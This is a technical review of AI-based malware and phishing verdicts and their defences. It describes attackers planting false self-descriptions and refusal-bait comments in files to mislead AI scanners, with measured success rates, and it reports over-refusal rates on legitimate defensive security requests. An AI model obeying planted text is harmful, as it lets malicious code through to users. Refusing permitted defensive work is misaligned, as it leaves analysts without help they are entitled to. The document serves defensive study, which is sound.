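The other two models never answered "benign", but a downgrade to "suspicious" can still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the items labelled malicious. The table may overstate this effect for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro labelled nine of them "suspicious" both before and after the change.

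On 40 malicious Linux programs, Gemini changed 16 verdicts from malicious to benign, and the other two models again changed none. The false claims fitted these programs less well, because many resembled software for hijacking small internet-connected devices.

Cisco Talos tested techniques it had found in real malware, and the best of them steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*). An attacker who can see the verdicts and try again would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.65³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts, if the attempts are independent and each has a 35% chance.

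### Attempts in real malware

*GuardBreaker* (2026), published on 10 September by the security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request of the kind that developers train models to refuse. ESET concludes that the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code, which downloaded further malware. In June, security writer Bruce Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reported a similar comment in spyware.

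Fetterman traced text aimed at language models in 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest sample is a script that opens with text falsely describing it as harmless. Over the next 15 months, Talos saw the same description in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

These cases show that attackers expect models to read their files. They don't show how often the text works or how common it is. Talos searches specifically for such text, so the 84 samples can't show what share of files contain it. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) looked for such text on real phishing sites and found no clear example aimed at a model.

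Fetterman argues that text written to mislead the model is always detectable because it has to be readable. This holds for a direct order to the model, which an ordinary program has no reason to contain. But the text in the ALIBI experiment resembled the description of a real product, so a filter that removed it would probably also remove similar text from legitimate programs.

### Telling the model to distrust the file

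The easiest defence is to warn the model in its prompt. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that an attacker might have written the strings, names and metadata in a file, and that it should verify any claims a program contained about itself. In a repeat of the original test, Gemini judged 29 of the 35 altered programs benign. With the warning, it judged 15 (43%) benign. Every program in the study was malicious, so the warning's effect on false alarms is unknown. It could well increase them, because legitimate software also contains descriptions of itself.

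When Koide and colleagues planted misleading text in phishing pages, giving models detailed guidance on how to inspect a page cut GPT-5's failure rate from 39.9% to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's from 65.1% to 76.2%. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) studied tools that find accidental flaws in code, and found that analysing the code in isolation and filtering out unverifiable comments protected the tools much better than instructions did.

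### Separating claims from facts

A stronger defence establishes facts outside the model, with programs that don't interpret the attacker's prose. Choi and colleagues propose a design along these lines:

1. A parser collects the text that the author could have written freely, such as names and descriptions, and labels it as claims.
2. A second program checks each claim against independent evidence and marks it verified, unverified or contradicted.
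3. The model receives the claims and the results of the checks in separate fields.

An unverified claim should never be the reason for a benign verdict. An operator could enforce this by asking the model to list the facts that its verdict depends on, and sending the item for review if any of them is an unverified claim. The checks themselves differ by type of content, as these examples illustrate:

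| Claim | Where to check it | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A program names a well-known company as its publisher | The file's digital signature | The company's certificate matches the signature |
| A package says it belongs to a popular project | The registry's upload records | An account that the project controls uploaded it |
| A web page shows a bank's logo | A list of the bank's domains | The page's address is on the list |
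| A command in an alert appears to be a backup job | The company's list of scheduled jobs | The list has the same command at the same time |

A digital signature depends on a secret key, which the publisher's software uses to sign a short fingerprint of the file. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature, using a public key that a certificate links to the publisher's name. The check fails if somebody has changed the signed contents. Text in the file stating that a company signed it doesn't affect this check, though a model might take it as evidence.

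A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes malware that posed as a recipe application and carried a certificate issued to a company called Global Tech Allies. The malware would probably have passed a signature check until the certificate was revoked. A package uploaded from a stolen account would also pass a check of the upload records. A verified claim about a file's origin should therefore count as one piece of evidence. Many honest developers don't sign their programs, so a missing signature should leave the claim unverified but isn't enough to judge the file malicious.

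A similar rule can apply to what the model writes. *Malaika* (2026) describes a system that ties each behaviour in a malware report to evidence in the program. The system attributed behaviours more precisely than earlier systems based on language models, but that does not mean it resists planted text.

### A measured defence for phishing sites

Choi and colleagues did not test their proposed checks. The closest measured example is Koide and colleagues' defence for phishing detection. It marks the page's content as untrusted, gives the model a list of genuine domains for the brand the page appears to represent, and checks that the answer has the required format.

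The researchers built imitation login pages for ten brands. All four models identified every page as phishing when it contained no misleading text. The researchers then made 2,000 versions with misleading text and counted anything other than a phishing verdict as a failure, including refusals and unreadable answers. They also ran the defence on 250 ordinary benign websites.

| Model | Failures, plain request | Failures, with defence | Benign sites flagged, plain request | Benign sites flagged, with defence |
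|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence nearly eliminated GPT-5's failures without measurably increasing false alarms. With Gemma 3, more than a third of the attacks still worked, and the model labelled a quarter of the benign sites as phishing. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence that works with one model will work with another.

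The imitation pages were an easy case because they copied famous brands and their addresses were random letters. On altered copies of 25 real phishing sites, GPT-5's failures fell from 52.0% to 8.9%. The planted messages were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to the defence might succeed more often. An attacker who imitated a brand missing from the list would face only the other two parts of the defence.

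### Treating a refusal as no verdict

Some software flags content only if the model's answer contains the word "malicious". It would treat a refusal as a benign verdict, which is what an attacker who plants refusal text wants.

Refusals also occur when no attacker is trying to cause them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement that the work was authorised, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed the statement. The models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so current rates may differ. The problem persisted in 2026, when safety filters blocked most of Talos's early attempts to use Anthropic's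 Fable.

Suppose that, in the running example of 7,400 packages, planted text makes the model refuse to judge 10 of the 100 malicious ones, and the model also refuses to judge 1% of the 7,300 benign ones by accident. Of the 83 packages left without a verdict, 12% are malicious, about nine times the base rate. Treating all 83 as benign would let through 10 malicious packages, while treating them all as malicious would cause 73 false alarms. If the software records "no verdict" instead, a second tool or a person can decide.

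The software first checks that the answer contains one of the permitted labels. If it doesn't, the software can try again with the comments removed or with another model and, if that fails, use a trained classifier, which cannot refuse. Any case still unresolved goes to a person, and the package stays unpublished or the alert stays open until that person decides.

This takes time, and Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026) warns that an attacker can use the delay to complete the attack. Talos recommends that teams track how often a model gives a usable answer. A sudden rise in refusals could mean that attackers are planting text that causes them, or that the model's provider has changed its filters. Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" closer to "benign" than to "suspicious" because it triggers no immediate action. Recording "no verdict" also leads to no action unless someone is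 assigned to follow it up.

### What a checking stage should read

A classifier that checks the model's verdicts can catch some of these errors if the attacker doesn't control the classifier's inputs. The model's explanation is the worst choice of input. In the ALIBI experiment, Gemini's wrong verdicts came with well-structured reasons and high stated confidence. A classifier given only those reasons, which describe an ordinary, harmless program, would probably label the program harmless too, so its errors would be strongly correlated with the model's.

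A second stage that reads the same text can still be misled, even when it is asked a narrower question. Koide and colleagues tested two such questions on 40 altered pages. GPT-5 failed 12.5% of the time when asked to name the brand a page represented, and 20.0% when asked whether the page requested login details.

A classifier that reads the file directly is less exposed to misleading text because it works from measured features, not from what the text argues. But added text can change some of those features. In the ALIBI study, Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, detected 39 of the 50 original programs but missed 10 of those 39 after they were altered, even though their executable code was unchanged.

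No input is completely beyond an attacker's reach, but some are much harder to falsify than others:

| Input to the checking stage | What an attacker has to do to falsify it |
|---|---|
| The model's explanation | Mislead the model |
| Names, comments and metadata | Edit the text |
| Features of the executable code | Rewrite the code and keep the attack working |
| Behaviour when the program runs | Hide the attack during the test |
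| The publisher's signature | Obtain or steal a certificate |
| The age and history of the uploading account | Steal an established account, or build one up over time |
| The company's own records of past contact with a sender | Break into the company's systems or the sender's account |

A false claim that misleads the model produces a benign verdict, so the classifier also has to check the packages that the model passed. Checking them is practical for an automatic classifier but not for a person.

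## Can the model itself show when its verdict is wrong?

Before adding a trained classifier, an operator can look for signs of error in the model's own output. The operator can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities it assigned to its words, repeat the question several times, ask the model to check its answer, or examine its written reasons. If any of these methods reliably identified wrong verdicts, a trained classifier would add little.

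### Calibration and separation

A useful confidence figure is calibrated, and it also separates right verdicts from wrong ones by being higher for the right ones. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Software sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

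Here n is the number of verdicts in the bin and N is the total. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the example of a model that is always 100% sure but right only 20% of the time, so its ECE is 0.8. AUROC measures separation, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

A low ECE doesn't help an operator find the errors. The model in the running example classifies 90.1% of packages correctly. If it gave 90.1% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about any constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy.

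AUROC can also mislead when malicious items are rare. Suppose the same model gives 99% confidence with every "benign" verdict and 90% with every "malicious" one. Nearly all its benign verdicts are right and most of its malicious ones are wrong, so the AUROC is 0.99. But the confidence adds no information beyond the verdict, so it can't help an analyst find the 95 malicious packages among the 825 flagged. An operator should calculate AUROC separately for benign and malicious verdicts.

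### Stated confidence

Asking the model for a confidence score along with its verdict takes only a few extra tokens, and some systems act on the score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that closes a security alert if the model calls it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. In the design by Tsegai and colleagues, the instructions allow a score of 0.8 or higher only when the evidence directly supports the verdict, however persuasive the arguments were.

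No published test appears to report an AUROC for stated confidence on malware or phishing verdicts. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) reports the closest test, in which models diagnosed faults from recorded Wi-Fi traffic. The models stated a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 for identifying diagnoses that needed review, about the same as the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues got from hedging words. If an alert model's stated confidence clustered in the same way, a threshold of 0.7 would hold back very few of its benign verdicts.

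For phishing emails, Ganiuly and Smaiyl report an ECE of 0.030 for GPT-4 and 0.034 for Llama 3 8B. Lower is better, but GPT-4 classified 96.6% of the emails correctly, so claiming 100% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of 0.034. The researchers had also adjusted the confidence figures before measuring ECE, using emails with known labels. Their method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each figure by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, 95% becomes 81%. Using the same constant for every figure keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

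This kind of adjustment also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model rates some items in a balanced test set as 90% likely to be malicious, and 90% of them are, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a registry with 73 benign packages for every malicious one, the odds for the same rating fall to 9 to 73, which means about 11% of the packages with that rating are malicious.

### Token probabilities

As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reading the probabilities of the tokens it chose takes almost no extra computation, but not every provider reveals them. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) could not get them for GPT-5.4's answers in *CorrectGuard*.

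Lin, Liu and Fan (2025), in *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*, combined the probabilities into one length-normalised figure:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of one token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the cube root is 0.71. For an answer twice as long with the same mix of probabilities, the product is 0.13, but the sixth root is still 0.71. Without the root, longer answers would look less certain just because they were longer.

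The formula can give an uncertain label a high score if it also covers the explanation. Suppose a model writes 49 tokens of explanation with a probability of 0.98 each, then writes its label with a probability of 0.5. The result is 0.967, compared with 0.98 if the label had been as likely as the other tokens. Using the label's probability alone avoids this, but a model that has just written an argument that an email is phishing will probably give "phishing" a high probability even if the argument is bad.

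Lin and colleagues gave emails to two small models and used the more confident model's answer. On one collection, this was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the better model alone. On a second collection, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the better model alone. Confidence affects the result only when the two models disagree. Choosing between them at random in those cases would have been right about 90.4% of the time on the second collection, so using confidence was no better than chance there. Each test had about 1,000 emails, and using confidence instead of choosing at random changed the number of correct answers by only about ten.

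Results on general tasks are also mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well but were badly calibrated. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC 3.8 percentage points higher than token probabilities did. The best method combined the two and gained another 0.9 points. When a model wrote "95", for example, this method averaged over all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. By contrast, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence usually performs worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

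Models can also make many errors even when they give their answers high probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that only about 74% of the answers to which two small models gave a probability of at least 95% were right. Rejecting the least certain fifth of answers raised accuracy by just 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the signal.

### Agreement across repeated runs

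An operator can also send the same request several times and count how many runs give the most common verdict. For longer answers, software can group the responses by meaning and measure how widely they are spread, a method called semantic entropy. Each extra run adds a call, so in the running example, four extra runs on the 825 flagged packages would take 3,300 calls, while four on every package would take 29,600.

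Verdicts can change a lot between runs even when overall scores are steady. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested scanners for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions and code. Over three runs on one dataset, two scanners changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the skills, while F1 scores across the study were mostly stable. This is possible because a scanner that catches 60 of 100 malicious skills in every run has the same recall even if it catches a different 60 each time.

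Other tests found fewer changes. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), 5.5% of verdicts differed between runs at a temperature of zero, because of small variations in hardware arithmetic, and 9.0% differed between wordings of the prompt. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three other Claude models, about 81% of runs gave the most common verdict for their prompt. In *MARS* (2026), exact agreement over ten runs on malware ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%. Agreement was lower on malicious files than on benign ones in 17 of 18 combinations, so an unstable verdict may be a reason to examine a file more closely.

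The most encouraging result comes from *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which tests how well models find accidental flaws in code. Of the flaws that models reported in all five runs, 86% matched a finding by Snyk's own scanner, compared with only 15% of those reported in fewer runs. Using appearance in all five runs to separate matches from other reports gives an AUROC of about 0.86. But Snyk sells the scanner, and a report that doesn't match its findings may still describe a real flaw.

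Repeating the judgment can expose a wrong verdict when the model is unsure, because each run samples from the same probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of judging a package correctly, five runs will all agree only about 9% of the time, and the disagreement is a warning. If it has a 99% chance of judging the package wrongly, all five runs will give the same wrong verdict 95% of the time. More runs give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but not of whether that answer is correct. For example, if the encoded block in @kittycad/lib misled a model every time, ten runs would produce ten false alarms.

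Majority voting has the same weakness. A vote of five runs cuts the error rate to 32% on packages that a model misjudges 40% of the time, but raises it to 68% on those it misjudges 60% of the time. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the model's error probability on each package stays the same. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that answers to the same prompt can share a line of reasoning and fail in the same way.

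In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the two kinds of error on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as stable if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
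| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's check of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The spread of repeated answers was usually worse than guessing at detecting stable errors. By definition these errors don't vary, while some right answers do, so the wrong answers look more certain. Larger models made fewer unstable errors but no fewer stable ones. The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on malware. If the pattern holds for newer models, repetition will detect a smaller share of their errors.

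Repeated runs can recover some missed items. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of one program each reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws, and three scans together found, on average, 76% of what all ten found. But repeating the scan can't reveal flaws that the system is unable to recognise.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the model sees the question and its own answer, replies "Y" or "N" when asked whether the answer is correct, and then answers again. Software can also use the probability of "Y" as a score. Checking a verdict on a package this way roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to read the code again.

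The second request usually contains no new evidence. The model has the same training and reads the same file, including whatever misled it, along with its earlier verdict. If it gave too much weight to encoded blocks the first time, it will probably do so again. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites research in which models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, apparently because the errors they still make are more fundamental.

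Asking a model to double-check can also make it abandon a right answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied this in three small models by training a detector on their internal activity. When the models had to reply briefly, a detector trained to recognise which wrong answers they would correct also partly predicted which right answers they would give up (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69). This suggests that the models were partly just reacting to being doubted. When they had room to reason, the detector added no information beyond their initial confidence. An operator who wants a genuine check should therefore let the model reason before it answers, though this takes more computation than a one-letter reply.

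A closely related model may repeat an error that a less closely related one might avoid, because it learned from similar data. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made stable errors. But their evidence that closely related models make worse checkers is weak. For Qwen2.5 7B, a trained detector that used only the model's own internal activity had an AUROC of 0.825 on stable science errors. Adding the activity of a much larger Qwen model raised this to 0.869, and adding that of a large Llama model instead raised it only slightly more, to 0.879.

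Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu and colleagues gave six models 1,468 functions to check for accidental flaws. All six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and all six missed the same 37 real flaws. Their agreement would have made those wrong verdicts look more reliable.

### The written explanation

A wrong verdict might come with worse reasons than a right one. Hu and colleagues tested this with VERA, a program that audits explanations of code flaws in three steps:

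1. The model fills in a structured record instead of writing free prose. It lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how they change along each path through the code, names any flaw, and gives a verdict.
2. Eight checks compare the record with the code and look for contradictions within it. Ordinary programs do most of this work, and a language model handles claims that need interpretation.
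3. VERA reports which claims failed.

In one example, a model correctly detected that a function used memory after releasing it, but identified the wrong line because it relied on an outdated comment. VERA can catch this error by looking for the operation that releases the memory.

Errors like this were as common behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones:

| Check | Right verdicts that failed it | Wrong verdicts that failed it |
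|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| It uses only paths that it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| It leaves out no steps | 31% | 31% |
| It tracks changes in memory correctly | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict follows from the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

None of these checks predicts a wrong verdict better than chance. The last one has an AUROC of 0.475. A filter that rejected every verdict with a faulty record would discard right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate. Comparing the reasoning with the label might have caught eight of PyFEX's ten false alarms, but these results suggest it could also reject many correct verdicts.

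However, VERA also makes mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in records, its check of variables and operations caught 53 to 68% of them. With GPT-4.1 as the interpreter, VERA caught only 20 to 47% of planted assumptions that the code did not support. Some failures may also mean that a model understood the code but filled in the record badly. The paper reports that a language model reading free prose overlooked 87% of the faulty cases, but this figure treats every fault that VERA found as real. The study covers accidental flaws, so results for malicious code might differ.

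Anand and colleagues got better results for explanations of attacks in system logs. A language model compared each explanation with a description of the real attack and scored it from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was real and 4.64 for lateral movement. On a sample of 30 explanations, the model's score was within one point of the human raters' consensus 93% of the time.

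These scores cover only attacks that the models correctly identified, so they can't show whether wrong verdicts have worse explanations. GPT-5, for example, scored a perfect 5 for lateral movement although it missed nearly all the cases. The lower average for alerts may partly reflect the test's lenient scoring. A model could get credit for flagging an unrelated part of a log, and its explanation would then describe the wrong events. The two Gemini models, which raised by far the most false alarms on this task, had the lowest scores.

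Explanations of malicious packages were less accurate. In the test by Ryan and colleagues, 73.9% of answers about specific indicators mixed correct indicators with false ones. An analyst could still use such an answer as a list of places to look, but would have to check each item.

### What a trained stage can still use

A signal too weak to act on alone may still improve a combined estimate. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gave uncertainty scores to a classifier that had learned from answers with known labels. The classifier's estimates were consistently better than the original scores, though the best type of classifier varied by task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, argues that raw signals are only evidence, and that a system has to learn from labelled examples how likely success is for each pattern of signals. For instance,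 when four of five runs agree, the verdict might have a 95% chance of being right for phishing emails and a 60% chance for Windows drivers.

A model's internal activity can show signs of even its stable errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small network on the models' internal activity and tested it on a set of questions it had not trained on. Its AUROC on stable errors was 0.69 to 0.79, which rose to 0.79 to 0.88 when they added a second model's internal activity. An operator can do this only with models whose internal activity is accessible, which rules out most commercial ones.

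Shaikh identifies confidently wrong answers as the main limit on this approach. If, on every run, a model gives a harmless package the same verdict, confidence and kind of explanation as real malware, a classifier that sees only those signals can't tell the two apart. It would need evidence from outside the model's answers.

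## How does a trained classifier check a model's verdict?

A checking stage combines weak signals from the model with evidence about the item that the model did not use or never received. A classifier learns from past verdicts how much weight to give each piece of evidence, then estimates the probability that a new verdict is right. The software accepts the verdict, overturns it or defers, depending on that probability.

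### Building the stage

Call the classifier g(x, v, s). Here x is a set of facts about the item, v is the model's verdict, and s is the model's signals, such as its stated confidence or how many of five runs agreed. Building the stage takes five steps:

1. Collect items with known labels, preferably recent ones from the stream that the system will judge. The model may have read about older malware in training, which would make its verdicts look more reliable than they are on new items.
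2. Run the model on every item, with the version, prompt and settings it will have in use. Record each verdict and its signals.
3. Mark each verdict right or wrong by comparing it with the label.
4. Train the classifier to predict that mark from x, v and s.
5. Use labelled items from outside the training set to calibrate the classifier's probabilities and choose its cut-offs.

In pseudocode:

```
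TRAIN
for each labelled item (x, label):
    v, s = run_model(x)
    save (features(x), v, s, right = (v == label), date)
keep near-identical items together
split by date into old, recent and newest
g = fit_classifier(old)
calibrate g and choose low[v] and high[v] on recent
measure recall and false positive rate on newest

CHECK(x)
v, s = run_model(x)
if v is missing:  return DEFER
p = g(features(x), v, s)      # probability that v is right
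if p >= high[v]:  return v
if p <= low[v]:   return opposite(v)
return DEFER
```

Attackers may upload the same code under many names, so near-identical items have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the classifier can score well just by memorising the copies. Splitting by date imitates real use, where a classifier has to judge attacks newer than the ones it learned from.

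If the only labels are "malicious" and "benign", the probability that a "malicious" verdict is right equals the probability that the package is malicious, so overturning the verdict means labelling the package "benign". If the model can also answer "suspicious", knowing that a verdict is wrong isn't enough to tell which of the other two labels is right. The stage can then accept the verdict or defer, but it can't overturn it without estimating which of those two is right.

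The learned answer-scorer dates back to FrugalGPT, a 2023 system for reducing the cost of using language models. According to Shaikh, FrugalGPT queries models from cheapest to most expensive and stops when a scorer rates an answer as adequate. It only chooses between keeping an answer and querying a more expensive model.

Shaikh checks a model's answer while the model is still writing it, so that the task can be handed to a stronger model partway through. In a first test, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand tasks to one with 7 billion. At equal cost, this worked better than checking finished answers. The method could shorten a long investigation of an alert, but it wouldn't help with a one-word verdict, which is too short to interrupt.

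### One flagged package

Suppose the model flags a new version of a charting package because it contains a long encoded block. The classifier is naive Bayes, one of the simplest kinds. It starts with the odds that a flag is right and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence. All numbers in this example are invented.

In the running example, 95 flags are right and 730 are false alarms, so the starting odds that a flag is right are 95/730, or 0.13. Each ratio is the share of right flags with a piece of evidence divided by the share of false alarms with it. If all five runs agree for 90% of right flags and 60% of false alarms, agreement has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the model states a confidence of 0.95 equally often for both, that evidence has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

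The table compares the new version with a hypothetical one from an attacker who has gained access to the project.

| Evidence | Genuine version | Ratio | Attacker's version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | Five of five | 1.5 | Five of five | 1.5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Uploading account | Six years old | 0.2 | Joined last week | 3 |
| Code that runs at installation | Unchanged | 0.4 | Changed | 6 |
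| Encoded block | In the previous version too | 0.3 | New | 2 |
| Final odds | | 0.0047 | | 7.0 |
| Probability that the flag is right | | 0.5% | | 88% |

If the operator overturns flags at 1% or below and accepts them at 95% or above, the stage releases the genuine version and sends the attacker's version to an analyst. The model gave both versions the same verdict and signals, so only the evidence about their history distinguishes them.

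Naive Bayes treats each piece of evidence as independent, which can make it overconfident. A version with no new installation code will often have no new encoded block either, so the last two ratios may count much the same fact twice. Without the ratio for the encoded block, the genuine version's probability would be 1.5%, and the stage would defer instead of overturning the flag. Logistic regression avoids some of this double counting by fitting all the weights together. Boosted trees such as XGBoost can also learn combinations of features.

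Packages that the model passed need different cut-offs. Among them, 5 are malicious and 6,570 are benign. If the model had passed the attacker's version, and the three facts about its history had the same ratios, the version would have a 2.7% chance of being malicious. The benign verdict would then be 97.3% likely to be right, so a cut-off of 95% would accept it, although many operators would want a person to look at a package with that level of risk.

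### Checking the verdict or judging the item afresh

A simpler design is to train a classifier on the items alone, then compare its label with the language model's. If the labels agree, the software accepts the verdict; otherwise it defers. Many existing malware and phishing detectors could serve as this classifier. It can learn from any labelled collection without running the language model on it, and it doesn't need retraining when the language model changes.

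But the comparison rule can't learn which mistakes the model tends to make. Suppose the model flags every package that has an encoded block, harmless or not, but its other flags are right 80% of the time. A classifier trained on the model's verdicts will learn to give a flag little weight when the package has an encoded block and a lot of weight when it doesn't, while the comparison rule handles a disagreement the same way in both cases.

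The two designs can also be combined by making the independent classifier's score another input to g, which then learns how much weight to give that score for each kind of item. The scores used to train g must be for items that the independent classifier did not train on. Otherwise they will be unrealistically accurate, and g will give them too much weight.

### What the classifier can read

| Input | What it is | What it adds | Main limits |
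|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Records about the item, such as the account's age or the sender's domain | Facts that may not be in the text the model read | New but honest publishers look suspicious, and some fields are easy to fake |
| Static features | Counts and patterns taken from a file without running it, such as which system functions it calls | Evidence that doesn't depend on what the text claims | Hidden code, and features that change when an attacker adds text |
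| Text embeddings | A long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar lists for similar texts | A way to find resemblance to earlier attacks without designing features by hand | Attackers control the wording, and errors may match the language model's |
| Internal activations | Numbers that the language model computes as it reads and answers | Signs of error that don't appear in the answer | The operator needs access to them, and they are specific to one model |

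An embedding may contain a thousand numbers or more. A classifier with only a hundred known errors to learn from could easily find patterns in those numbers that arose by chance. The risk is lower with five or ten well-chosen metadata fields.

Metadata is usually the best input for a first version of the classifier, because the language model often had no access to it and so couldn't have misread it. If the language model is open-weight, its activations are worth adding, since Tan and colleagues found that they can reveal some stable errors.

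### A test on invented package names

Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the invented name and waits for a programmer to install the package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a stage that checks such recommendations. As in checking a malware verdict, a language model answers first, then a classifier helps decide whether to accept the answer. The stage does not check malware verdicts itself, however, and a package with an invented name may be harmless.

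Software extracts the package names from the code in the model's answer and looks up each one on PyPI. If a name isn't registered there, it counts as invented. If it is registered, a random forest classifies the package from ten features by combining the votes of 400 decision trees.

Eight features describe the package's name, including its length, whether it contains words such as "super" or "ai", and how closely it resembles one of 15,000 popular names. The other two are metadata: the number of maintainers and whether the package has a link to GitHub, where many projects publish their code.

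The lookup alone would reject some correct code, because Python packages can be installed under one name and imported under another. For example, a programmer installs opencv-python but writes "import cv2". A third component, the reconciler, has a list of 24 such pairs. It runs only when the lookup finds nothing, and the installation name must then pass both the lookup and the classifier.

The lookup runs before the reconciler for security. If an attacker registered a package called cv2, a reconciler that ran first would match it to the trusted opencv-python and approve it. With the lookup first, the system finds the attacker's cv2, so the reconciler never runs and the classifier examines the package's own metadata.

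Raj and Sahu wrote 300 coding requests, including 105 designed to get the model to invent a package. Llama 3.1 8B answered first. If the stage flagged a name, the model tried again, and after a second failure Llama 3.3 70B answered instead.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| No flagged package on the first attempt | 186 |
| No flagged package after a retry | 28 |
| No flagged package after the larger model took over | 14 |
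| Still flagged | 72 |

Of the requests, 76% ended without a flagged package. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the stage itself determined which packages counted as invented.

Across all their runs, the stage flagged 179 of 823 names. PyPI had no package for 89 of the flagged names, and the classifier flagged the other 90, which were registered. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the invented names already exist as low-quality lookalikes, which a lookup alone would miss.

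Many of these 90 flags may be false alarms. Six of the names, accounting for 54 flags, are the correct names for importing well-known projects. "Pil" alone accounts for 36, and a program has to import the image library Pillow as PIL. The reconciler never ran because PyPI also has a package called pil. A warning is justified if the model recommended installing pil, but not if it wrote a normal import line. The paper does not separate the two cases, and the classifier can't, because its features describe only the package. Telling the classifier whether the name came from an install command or an import line would help.

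Preparing the input correctly made more difference than the classifier. An early version of the system gave up on 79% of requests, partly because it treated words such as "github" and "np", a common abbreviation in Python code, as package names. Fixing this and adding the reconciler reduced the figure to about 30%, although the two sets of requests were not identical.

### One classifier for several models

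Sahu had trained a separate classifier for each of seven language models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. To find out whether each model needed its own classifier, Raj and Sahu tested every classifier on the names produced by every model. Their first attempt was misleading because 72.9% of the rows used to test a classifier on another model's names contained names from its training data. They then split the 464 names so that none appeared in both the training and test data.

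After this correction, F1 ranged from 0.83 to 1, and no classifier did best on the model it was trained for. One classifier may therefore be enough for all the models. But each test set had only 2 to 12 invented names, too few to rule out large differences between classifiers.

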